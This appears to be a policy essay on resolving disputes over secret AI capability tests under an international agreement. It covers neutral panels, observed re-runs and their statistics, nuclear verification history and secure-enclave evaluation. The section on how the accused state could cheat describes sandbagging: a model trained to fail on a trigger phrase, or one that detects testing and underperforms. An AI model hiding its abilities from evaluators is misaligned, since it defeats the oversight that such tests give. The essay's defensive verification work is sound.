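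In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Neither version was false, but a reader of the public one would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

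A's verdict could mislead in the same way. A could truthfully announce a breach at 52 per cent while omitting a four-point margin of error. A panel should therefore compare the public statement with the secret file and say whether the statement represents the file fairly. METR has done this for two Anthropic reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later model, METR saw the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and the company answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

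In another case, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. When Anthropic planned to revise the report, METR published an updated review alongside its original one and explained the differences. A panel should do the same. It has to let A correct misunderstandings in its draft, but if it publishes only the final version, nobody can tell a correction from a concession made under pressure.

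Ajeya Cotra, who works on such reviews at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether the reviewers are any good. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly reviewer and nobody would notice. She concedes that redactions make full transparency impossible, and that her team's investigation of an incident at the AI company Hugging Face did not include its prompts or code. A panel on a secret test could publish less than METR because it has to protect the tasks. But it could still publish its working methods, how many hours the members spent on each pass, and what they asked for and did not get.

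METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and a treaty panel should not depend on goodwill. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. It says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but the company still decides whom to invite. If B suspected that A could replace a panel whose conclusions A disliked, B would have little reason to accept any finding in A's favor.

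### Where the experts would come from

The list of 40 experts may be the hardest part to arrange. The people who know most about testing advanced models work for a few companies and government institutes, mainly in the United States, China and Britain. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and at the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The chemical inspectorate also limits staff to seven years and loses experienced people as a result. An AI inspectorate with the same rules would train engineers who then left to work for the companies it inspects.

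Two existing bodies could supply some of the experts. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so at least 36 of them are neither American nor Chinese. But the panel's job is to summarise existing research in a yearly report, and military uses are outside its scope. It covers topics from jobs to human rights, so few of its members could judge whether a hacking task is fair. The United States also voted against the appointments and would be very unlikely to accept the panel's members as judges of American tests.

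The European Union's scientific panel does work closer to reviewing contested test results. It has up to 60 experts, who must have no ties to AI providers and must keep what they learn confidential. They advise the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, and can alert it when a model may pose a serious risk across the Union. But most of them are Europeans, so China may regard them as allies of Washington. American companies may regard them as part of their regulator. In a dispute between two countries other than the United States and China, they would be an obvious choice.

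Neither body has vetted its members for access to state secrets. An agreement would need its own list of vetted experts, and member states would have to start paying and training them years before the first dispute. Former employees of AI companies could qualify once they had sold their shares and spent a few years elsewhere. Countries such as Singapore, Japan and India could lend staff from their own AI institutes, provided those institutes had not worked on the test.

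The panel could also use AI models to search thousands of pages of transcripts for unusual passages, which would reduce the number of experts it needs. But the best models for this come from the United States and China, and either side might suspect the other's model of missing things. It would help to run one model from each country and have panel members read every passage that only one of them flags.

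Much of the panel's work does not require a specialist in advanced AI. Any good programmer can see that a grading program accepts an empty file, and a security engineer who has never trained a model can tell whether a simulated pump controller behaves like a real one. Countries with no stake in the dispute have hundreds of thousands of such people. The panel needs the rarer AI specialists mainly to judge whether A drew out the model's abilities fairly, and A can disclose most of the settings it used to do so without revealing a task. Two or three specialists among the seven panelists would probably be enough, and A and B could let their own experts argue about the settings in front of them.

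## Re-running the test in front of observers

With a neutral panel, B has to trust seven strangers. In an observed re-run, A repeats the test while observers from B or third parties watch. The observers never read the test items, so A could admit people it would refuse as cleared experts. No AI agreement provides for a re-run, and the protocol below is hypothetical. It continues the case where B's model passed 124 of 200 secret items, or 62 per cent, against a limit of 50 per cent.

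### From a sealed file to a second score

A has to prepare long before any dispute. Suppose it writes 1,000 items of the same kind and publishes a cryptographic commitment to each item and to the grading program. It draws 200 items at random for the first test, keeps the other 800 in reserve, and records the fingerprint of the model file it tested. If B contests the verdict, the re-run has six steps.

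| Step | What A and B do | What observers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the model and the test | B submits its model file, and A loads the items and the grading program | Whether the model's fingerprint matches the one from the first test, and whether A's files match the published codes |
| Agree the settings and the tolerance | Both sign a list of the prompt template, tools, attempts and computing budget, and state how far the two scores may differ | The whole list |
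| Draw the items | Each side reveals a number it had committed to, and the sum starts a public random-number program that picks 200 of the 800 items | Both numbers, and the numbers of the items drawn |
| Run | A program gives the items to the model one by one | When each item starts and stops, how many attempts it takes, and any crash |
| Grade | The grading program marks each answer | A pass or a fail beside each item number |
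| Compare | Both sides count the passes | The count, which anyone can repeat |

The observers can confirm, without seeing any questions, that A used the items it had committed to, in the order drawn. Each item's running time reveals a little about the length of the task, so A may prefer to show only the total.

Fresh items are necessary if A ran the first test through B's online service, because B's servers received all 200 items and B may have kept them. Fresh items also show whether the result depended on some peculiarity of the first 200. A could repeat the old items as well. Their difficulty has not changed, so only randomness in the model's answers can change the score, and the two results should be very close. A large gap would suggest that A misreported the first run or used different settings.

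The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, has published guidance that helps with the settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always grade different models' answers by the same criteria, but how they obtain the answers depends on the purpose. To compare prompts, they should keep everything else the same. To find out the best a model can do, they may have to adapt the prompt to the model. An AI agreement must therefore specify whether its limit applies to a model's usual performance or its best. The guidance also advises evaluators who refine a prompt over several rounds to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. A should give B that record and use only the final prompt in the re-run.

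### How far two honest runs can differ

The second score will almost never be exactly 62 per cent, even if nobody has made a mistake. A random draw may contain a few more hard items than the last one, and the model may solve a task on one day and fail it on the next. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score of 62 per cent on 200 items, it is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034,

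or 3.4 percentage points. The first score and the second both vary by that much, so the difference between them has a larger standard error of

√2 × 3.4 ≈ 4.9 points.

About 95 per cent of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 9.5 points. A second score from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent (105 to 143 passes) would therefore be ordinary.

Suppose the re-run gives 110 passes, or 55 per cent. A will point out that the model is still over the limit and that a gap of 7 points is normal. B will reply that sanctions should not rest on a test whose result drops by 7 points in a month. If they have not yet agreed on a tolerance, A will propose 10 points and B will propose 5, and each will be able to find a statistician who supports its number. They are much more likely to agree before the run, when neither knows which number it will need.

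They also need to know the drawback of each choice. With a tolerance of 5 points, two honest runs of the same test would differ by more than the tolerance about 28 per cent of the time, so B could overturn many sound verdicts by luck. A tolerance of 15 points would allow a second score of 47 per cent to count as confirming the first, even though it is below the limit.

Even a tolerance of 9.5 points shows only whether the two runs agree. Suppose the first result was badly wrong, and B's model would pass half of all such items. It would still have about a 26 per cent chance of getting 105 or more passes in the re-run, and A would claim confirmation. The agreement should therefore set a separate minimum for the second score. If A needs at least 112 passes, or 56 per cent, to uphold the verdict, a model that truly passes 50 per cent of items has only about a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful finding,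 while one that passes 62 per cent has about a 97 per cent chance of reaching the minimum. A result of 110 passes would then be consistent with the first run but too weak to uphold the verdict, and the two sides would have to draw more items.

Adding items only to the re-run has a limited effect. If A used all 800 reserve items, the tolerance would shrink only from 9.5 to about 7.5 points, because the first score would still be based on 200 items. Making the first test larger would be more efficient.

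### How the accused state could cheat

B wants a low score on the re-run. It also knows when the re-run will take place, but it may not have known the timing of the first test.

The accused state could submit an altered model. If the accuser, A, had the original file, it can detect any change by comparing fingerprints. If A only ever used an online service, it has no fingerprint to compare, but it can repeat some harmless questions from the first test and check whether the answers are as similar as two sets from one model usually are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using protected hardware to check that the code and weights under evaluation are the same as those in training or public use, though they doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state.

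A matching fingerprint does not prevent sandbagging. Before A first tested the model, B may have trained it to fail whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. During the talks about settings, B could then propose a small, reasonable-looking wording change that includes the phrase. The simplest safeguard is to keep the prompt from the first run and let a neutral expert draft any correction. But a model can also detect that it is being tested and underperform without any signal.

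The model would have to lose 12 points to reach the limit, which happens by chance less than twice in a hundred honest re-runs. So a score low enough to clear B will usually look suspicious. But sabotage of the second run and a fault in the first would produce the same gap. A can separate the two explanations by mixing in public tasks of the same kind and format that the model attempted before the dispute. Suppose it passed 70 out of 100 of these then and passes only 50 now. Chance would produce so large a drop less than once in 200 trials, so the model is probably holding back. If it does as well as before on the public tasks but badly on the secret ones, a fault in A's first test becomes the more likely explanation.

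As a stronger check, a neutral body could briefly train a copy of the model on harmless tasks of the same kind. A model that lacks the skill needs a lot of training to acquire it, while a model that is hiding the skill may recover it almost at once. B may refuse to let outsiders modify its model, and it could object that they had taught the model the disputed skill.

B's third opportunity is to record the test items. If the model runs on B's own computers, they receive every question in full. To guard against this, the test can be run on machines that B does not control and that have no outside connection, then erased while both sides watch. If that is impossible, A must retire all 200 items. Four such re-runs would use up its reserve of 800, so the agreement would have to limit how many re-runs B may request.

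### What repetition cannot find

Suppose every task in A's collection has the same fault, such as a leftover file that gives away the solution. New tasks by the same authors will have the fault too, and the re-run will again give about 62 per cent. The observers will have watched a correctly run test confirm a wrong result, and B will be worse off than if it had never asked for the re-run. A re-run can expose an unlucky draw, a wrong model, a misreported score or settings that nobody can reproduce, but to find a biased test, someone has to read the tasks or measure the same skill in another way.

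The United States made this kind of error about Soviet nuclear tests. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, neither country could explode a nuclear weapon of more than 150 kilotons underground. The Americans estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the seismic waves that reached stations abroad, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain. The formula was

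M = A + B log q + bias correction,

where M is the strength of the waves, q is the explosive yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier explosions of known size. The United States kept its values for A and B classified, so the Soviet Union faced an accusation that rested partly on a secret calculation.

Most of the known explosions had taken place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does not weaken them this way, so an explosion there produced stronger waves than one of equal size in Nevada. The Americans had evidence of this effect from their own 1965 test in Alaska, where the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton device at 300 kilotons. Taking more readings of the same waves would not have corrected the error.

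In 1977 a scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet explosions. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated charges, from 1981 to 1990, of "likely" Soviet violations. With the best available correction, estimates for a few Soviet tests were still above the 150-kiloton limit, but no more than random scatter would produce if the country had kept to it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also traced the incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to allow for geology. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no clear violation of any nuclear test ban treaty.

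### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle how to measure nuclear explosions by measuring two of them together. Each country set off a device at its own test site while scientists from the other took readings there. The American explosion was in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet one was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. They had agreed on yields between 100 and 150 kilotons.

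The Americans wanted to promote a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder measures how quickly it shortens, which indicates the yield. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this measurement is also indirect, and that misjudging the distance by one metre shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. At both sites the Americans hung six cables in the hole with the bomb and six in a second hole. The Soviet team installed its own sensors in the same holes, and both countries recorded the seismic waves from far away. Before the experiment, the Americans had given the Soviets a CORRTEX unit to take apart.

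The results reached the public through newspapers.

| Explosion | Measurement | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | American CORRTEX | 155 to 163 |
| Nevada | Soviet seismic stations | 140 |
| Semipalatinsk | American on-site reading | 115 |
| Semipalatinsk | Soviet on-site reading | 122 |

The Nevada figures come from the Washington Post and the Soviet news agency TASS, as van der Vink and Paine recount. The Semipalatinsk figures come from the New York Times, as cited in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991), which notes that the official figures were still classified three years later. The United States also refused to publish earlier Soviet yields it had received, even though the Soviet Union had given permission.

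America's preferred instrument had thus measured an American test above the treaty limit. US officials replied that the explosion was clearly below the limit, and they may well have been right. Washington claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a true yield of 140 kilotons could produce a reading as high as 182. TASS exploited the reading anyway. The two countries had anticipated part of this problem in the 1970s, when they agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Without a similar allowance, an AI agreement could leave its strictest enforcer accused of a violation on the basis of its own preferred test.

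The experiment could expose a bias because different methods measured the same explosion. In an AI dispute, B could bring its own secret test of the same skill. A neutral operator would run both tests on B's model and on several older models that both sides know well. If one of the older models scores 60 per cent on A's test and 25 per cent on B's, the disagreement is about the tests as well as B's model. Neither side would have to reveal any test items. However, the comparison cannot show which test is right. Seismologists could calibrate their formula with explosions of known yield, but nobody has a model whose ability to break into control systems is known in that way.

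Opinions differ on how much the experiment achieved. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits it with making the treaty's ratification in 1990 possible. Several participants thought the personal contact mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered the chance to meet American nuclear physicists its main result. Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX, and that Washington insisted on CORRTEX partly to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the method could not help verify. The US statement on the day of the second explosion (Reagan Library, 1988) lends them some support, since it declared the experiment a success for "our preferred method" and urged Moscow to accept its routine use.

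The accusation faded slowly. In February 1990 the US government stopped calling Soviet violations "likely", but still told Congress that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The experiment could not refute this, because it had measured two new explosions, and each host knew the other side was watching. B should likewise not expect a re-run to make everyone drop the first verdict.

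### Joint tests by AI institutes

Several governments have already tested the same AI models together, though none had accused another of breaking an agreement. They did so through a group that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and issued the guidance about settings under a later name. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In a first trial in the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores.

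| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, the highest and lowest scores were at first 6.5 points apart. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two had used the same examples. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the gap came from how their programs picked the answer out of the model's text and how long they let the model write. After they corrected these differences, the gap was 1.6 points.

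If Singapore had repeated its test in front of observers, the re-run would probably not have revealed this fault, because the same program would have produced a score of about 89.9 per cent again. The error was found because other institutes had written their own code. In a dispute, a neutral institute could therefore write a second grading program from A's written rules, and the observers could compare the two sets of passes and fails. The institute would have to see the test items, but A can accept this more easily from a neutral institute than from B.

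The 9.4-point gap on the reading test came mainly from different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others gave the model basic ones. In the constructed example, that gap would fall just within the 9.5-point tolerance, so a change of prompt could be mistaken for chance variation. It could also add to chance variation and push an honest re-run outside the tolerance. The two sides therefore have to sign the exact text of the prompts. The institutes also discussed registering experiments in advance.

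A second exercise compared results across languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third, in July 2025, is closer to the case of A and B because it tested AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls it the network's largest so far. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two sets of hacking tasks on two open models. They started from common settings, with ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time.

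Doubling the token limit brought almost no additional successes, although more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, lowered the accuracy of one model and hardly affected the other. A and B therefore cannot assume that settings taken from a test of another model are neutral.

The teams also found technical faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models had failed. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. This should worry B, because its model may score higher in the re-run if A has repaired such faults since the first test.

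In another part of the exercise, led by Singapore, two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely when handling sensitive information or facing fraud. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent, and in most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the humans. If A's grading program uses such a judge, a re-run will repeat its errors. The 2026 guidance recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. A could let neutral reviewers make this comparison during the re-run and show the observers the rate of disagreement.

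The network completed that guidance at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, but the guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves most questions about agents for later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also reports a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators should disclose their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as hacking datasets. An observed re-run divides the evidence in nearly the same way. But unlike A and B, these institutes could read each other's transcripts when their results diverged.

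### Observers and split samples

Under the rules for chemical weapons inspections, which use managed access at sensitive sites, a state that demands a challenge inspection may send an observer from its own country or a third one. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report must mention the refusal. The inspectors keep the observer informed and consider any suggestions, but they do not have to follow them. In an AI re-run, the observer would come from the accused side instead. The rule about refusals would suit a re-run well, because A could turn away a particular person but third parties would know that it had.

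The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives observers the same diplomatic protection as inspectors, except that only inspectors' samples and approved equipment are inviolable. A similar exception would let A search B's observers for cameras and recorders without causing a diplomatic incident. The annex also allows the inspected state to examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and exclude anything that does not match the approved description. For an AI test, the equivalent would be checking the agent software and grading program against their published codes. Chemical inspectors may not operate the plant they are inspecting and must ask its staff to do so. B's observers could likewise ask A's staff to repeat a step rather than touch a keyboard themselves.

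The convention's rules on samples are its most useful for a suspected state. When inspectors take a sample, the state may keep a portion or take a duplicate, so it can have its own tests done. It may also be present when inspectors analyse the sample on site. If the sample goes elsewhere, at least two laboratories from an approved list must analyse it, so no single laboratory decides the case.

In an AI test, the model's answers are the closest equivalent to a sample. At the end of the re-run, a program could make two encrypted copies of all the transcripts, one for A and one for B, while a neutral body keeps the key. B could not read its copy but could produce it later if A's copy seemed to have changed. Two institutes from an approved list could then decrypt the copies and grade the answers separately.

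Sport uses a simpler version of the observed re-run. An athlete pours a urine sample into two bottles, A and B, and seals both while a doping control officer gives instructions and watches. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in the A bottle, the athlete may ask for the B bottle to be tested and may attend its opening and analysis or send a representative. If the second analysis does not confirm the first, the finding is thrown out. In 2009 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned a lifetime ban on the Finnish biathlete Kaisa Varis because her sport's federation had not respected her right to attend.

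Testing the B bottle can reveal a mix-up or contamination in the laboratory, but not a flaw in the method, because the second analysis normally uses the same method. Its strength is that both bottles are filled at the same time, so the athlete cannot prepare for the second analysis, whereas state B has weeks to prepare for a re-run. An AI agreement could achieve the same thing by having a neutral body seal a copy of the model on the day of the first test. That is easy when anyone can download the weights. With an unreleased model, state B would have to let a copy leave its building, and state A would have to send its secret test items to wherever that copy runs.

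## Secure facilities for testing and review

The model and the test could be brought to a data centre under neutral control, with hardware that both sides have checked and can monitor. Nobody appears to have built one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the fullest plan, which is meant for a state that wants to prove its own compliance. A and B could also use such a facility to repeat a disputed test, and a neutral panel could read the evidence there.

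### A building that neither side controls

A third country or an international body would run the centre, preferably in a country with no close ties to A or B. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless A and B both agreed. The host country could still seize or close the centre. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest setting up centres in several countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close one.

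Inspectors from A and B would examine the machines and cabling at the start. They would return when someone replaced a part or one side raised a challenge, and sometimes at random. Between visits, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would detect tampering without recording the computation itself. Very detailed readings of a chip's power use can reveal the data it is processing, so the two states would have to share only average readings.

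The safest centre would have no outside connection. Separate couriers would bring the encrypted files and the keys. But A and B could not then monitor the site from home, and Harack and colleagues do not know how the two states could reliably verify such a facility.

Each side might also keep the right to wipe, or even destroy, every device in the building that can store data, without asking the other. That would protect its secrets if the host sent in soldiers, but it would also let a state that expected to lose stop the run. Since both states keep their originals at home, a wipe would destroy little except the run in progress. The agreement could treat an unexplained wipe as a concession by the state that ordered it.

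Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to the security problems. Few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states still have to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

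### One disputed test, from delivery to result

Inside the building, A and B would rely on confidential computing, which runs a program in protected hardware so that neither side sees the other's data. The protected area, called an enclave, encrypts everything it holds in memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The chip also uses a secret installed at the factory to sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software is running.

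Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use an enclave to test a secret model on secret questions. Adapted to the constructed case in which B's model passed 124 of 200 items against a limit of 50 per cent, the procedure would have five steps:

1. A and B agree on the software, from the operating system to the program that gives the items to the model. Each side builds it from the same public source code. Both builds must produce identical files, so both sides know which fingerprint to expect.
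2. The enclave starts and signs its attestation. A and B each check the signature and the fingerprint. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the attestation to include, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.
3. B sends its encrypted model, and A its encrypted items and answer keys. Only the enclave can decrypt them. The program compares both with the cryptographic commitments that A and B made earlier.
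4. The model attempts the items, and the program grades the answers.
5. The enclave releases the agreed result and shuts down, which erases its memory.

The comparison in the third step works only if B's commitment covers the model it actually uses. Harack and colleagues propose that B's data centre produce commitments automatically as it trains and runs its models, so that B could not deliver a weaker model to the neutral site.

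Either side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues allow this if the hidden parts can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This works well for B's model code but poorly for A's grading program, because a program that sends nothing out can still count wrong answers as right. A should leave the grading rules open, or at least let B submit a dummy model that returns blank answers. If the dummy scores above zero, the grading is faulty.

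The model would have to run without internet access, because it could otherwise send secrets out. A's tasks about industrial control systems would need a simulated network inside the building. If A had let the model search the web in the first test, the two scores would not be comparable.

### Open machinery and secret questions

Harack and colleagues want the hardware designs and software to be open, so that engineers from both states, and anyone else, could look for flaws, perhaps for cash rewards. They want at least some of the test questions to stay secret. Each state would have its own questions, which it would never show to another state or to the public.

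Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to argue that testers may need to hide their methods as well. Software in the cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other readings to recognise an official test, and ran the emission controls properly only then. Bucknall and colleagues suspect that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without knowing the test in detail. That is an argument against publishing all of A's settings before the first run. A could disclose them afterwards, once the score is on record.

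Bucknall and colleagues call the wider difficulty the mutual privacy problem. Let P_A be the information that A wants to keep from B, and R_A the information that A needs from B. Let P_B and R_B be the same for B. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

P_A ∩ R_B ≠ ∅ and P_B ∩ R_A ≠ ∅,

that is, if each needs something that the other wants to hide.

In an ordinary evaluation, the developer mainly wants assurance that the tester is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting the model. An enclave can provide much of that assurance, and the developer has little need to read the test items. In a dispute, however, B needs to know whether the items are fair, so they belong to R_B. Even a secure enclave cannot meet that need if it hides the items from B.

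### When the test is a spying tool

B also has to worry about what A might learn. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test that checks whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern on military equipment. The result could expose a weakness in the armed forces that use the model.

Suppose A hides 8 camouflage images among its 200 items. If the enclave reports a pass or a fail for each item, A learns exactly which patterns the model recognises. A learns much less from the total alone, because the 8 images can change it by at most 8 passes, and its standard error is already about 7 passes (3.4 points).

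B wants the individual results because they help it find faulty items. The program could encrypt these so that only B can read them, and give A just the total. A could get around this by filling the whole test with camouflage images, or by running it twice, with and without the 8. The agreement therefore has to limit the number of runs, and someone has to check that the items are about control systems.

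Whoever checks the items, or writes a program to check them, could be a spy too. Harack and colleagues compare this to the old political question of who watches the watchers, and they suggest five partial remedies.

| Remedy | How it would apply to A's test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewers | Experts from other states read the hidden items | They learn A's secrets, and may miss a well-disguised question |
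| Public checking programs | A published program searches the items for unrelated subjects | A can study the program and write items that get past it, though this takes effort |
| Several private checking programs | Different states run their own programs and compare the results | If the results differ, people may have to find out which program is wrong |
| Random substitution | A declares what its test measures, and public items of that kind replace some of the secret ones; a sharp change in the results is suspicious | The declaration must be very precise |
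| Surprise checks | A commits to its items before it sees the checking program, then has to accept the check or refuse it openly | Each check works only once, because A can prepare for it next time |

The surprise check would suit A and B best, since A has to commit to its items anyway. B might supply a small AI model that reads all 200 items inside the enclave and reports how many concern something other than control systems. A would then fear that B was using the model to spy on the items. If the model outputs only a single number, it can reveal little, but the number could be wrong, and B could not tell which items the model had counted. A neutral panel would then have to read the items, even if it reported only a yes or a no.

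### What engineers have built

In 2024 the privacy software group OpenMined piloted parts of this procedure with staff from Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. In place of real secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computation took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Rival governments with real secrets to lose would take far longer.

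For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that also publishes a signed record linking the model, the test and the result. They ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three tests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on an AI chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and using an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip multiplied it by about 22. They expect that a version on AI chips could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

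A should worry more about the loss of accuracy than about the cost. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version on an AI chip. A drop of that size would take B's model more than halfway from 62 per cent to the limit. If the centre's hardware cannot hold the full model, B could gain a large advantage without cheating.

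The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model from Google DeepMind, on private questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI institute also tested the model, using its own secret prompts about harmful content. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip, where protection adds less than 5 per cent computing overhead. The 2024 pilot had missed the milestone of testing with real secrets on both sides, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

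Google owned the model and ran the cloud service that hosted the test. An enclave should keep out a dishonest cloud provider, but it cannot if the provider and the chip's manufacturer work together. That risk may be acceptable between a company and a standards group, but A and B would want someone else to run the machines. They would also need to test models that fill many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model.

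The US government is interested in the same software. CAISI's parent institute, NIST, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data. If this work succeeds, CAISI could run a private test such as PortBench on an unreleased model without handing over the questions to the model's developer.

### Attacks, suspect chips and mathematical proofs

Researchers have found ways to break several kinds of enclave. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others interfere with the chip or its memory. Manufacturers can fix many of these faults, but Harack and colleagues assume that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to a machine may defeat its protections. The facility therefore needs guards and sensors as much as it needs encryption.

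Rival states would find it harder to trust the chip's manufacturer, because nobody can inspect the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to trust that Nvidia had not built in a backdoor for the US government, and the United States would have the same worry about a chip from China's Huawei.

A and B could run the test on both kinds of chip and compare the results. Harack and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two independent safeguards that an attacker can defeat with probabilities of 20 and 5 per cent. The chance of defeating both is

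0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

so a false result that needs both would succeed only once in a hundred attempts. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several systems makes secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. With the same figures, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 0.24.

The second chip makes the score much more trustworthy but the test items less secure. A state that cares most about keeping its items secure would reasonably refuse the chip.

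Another option is to put the safeguards outside the AI chip, in simpler devices that both states can inspect or build together. Cankaya proposes a system that rival states could fit to existing data centres in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. Such devices would help to show which computations B had run, and so whether the model it delivered was the one it used, but they could not show whether A's test was fair.

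A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It proves mathematically that a statement, such as "this model passed 124 of these items", is true without revealing anything else about the data. Anyone can check it on their own computer. However, Schnabl and colleagues describe a leading method for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave, and Harack and colleagues consider such proofs impractical at scale. They also doubt that every question about compliance can be expressed as a statement that can be proved this way. Bucknall and colleagues examined two existing proposals and found that both let the developer see the whole audit, so they would hide B's model but not A's items.

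### The American and Chinese proposal

There is interest in these techniques in both China and the United States. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

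*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is the most notable joint work by Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and treats them as complementary. In the dispute between A and B, oversight could mean a panel that reads the test items, proof could mean commitments and attestations, and infrastructure could mean the neutral data centre. Contesting a result would require all three, since the panel needs a safe place to work and some assurance that its files are genuine.

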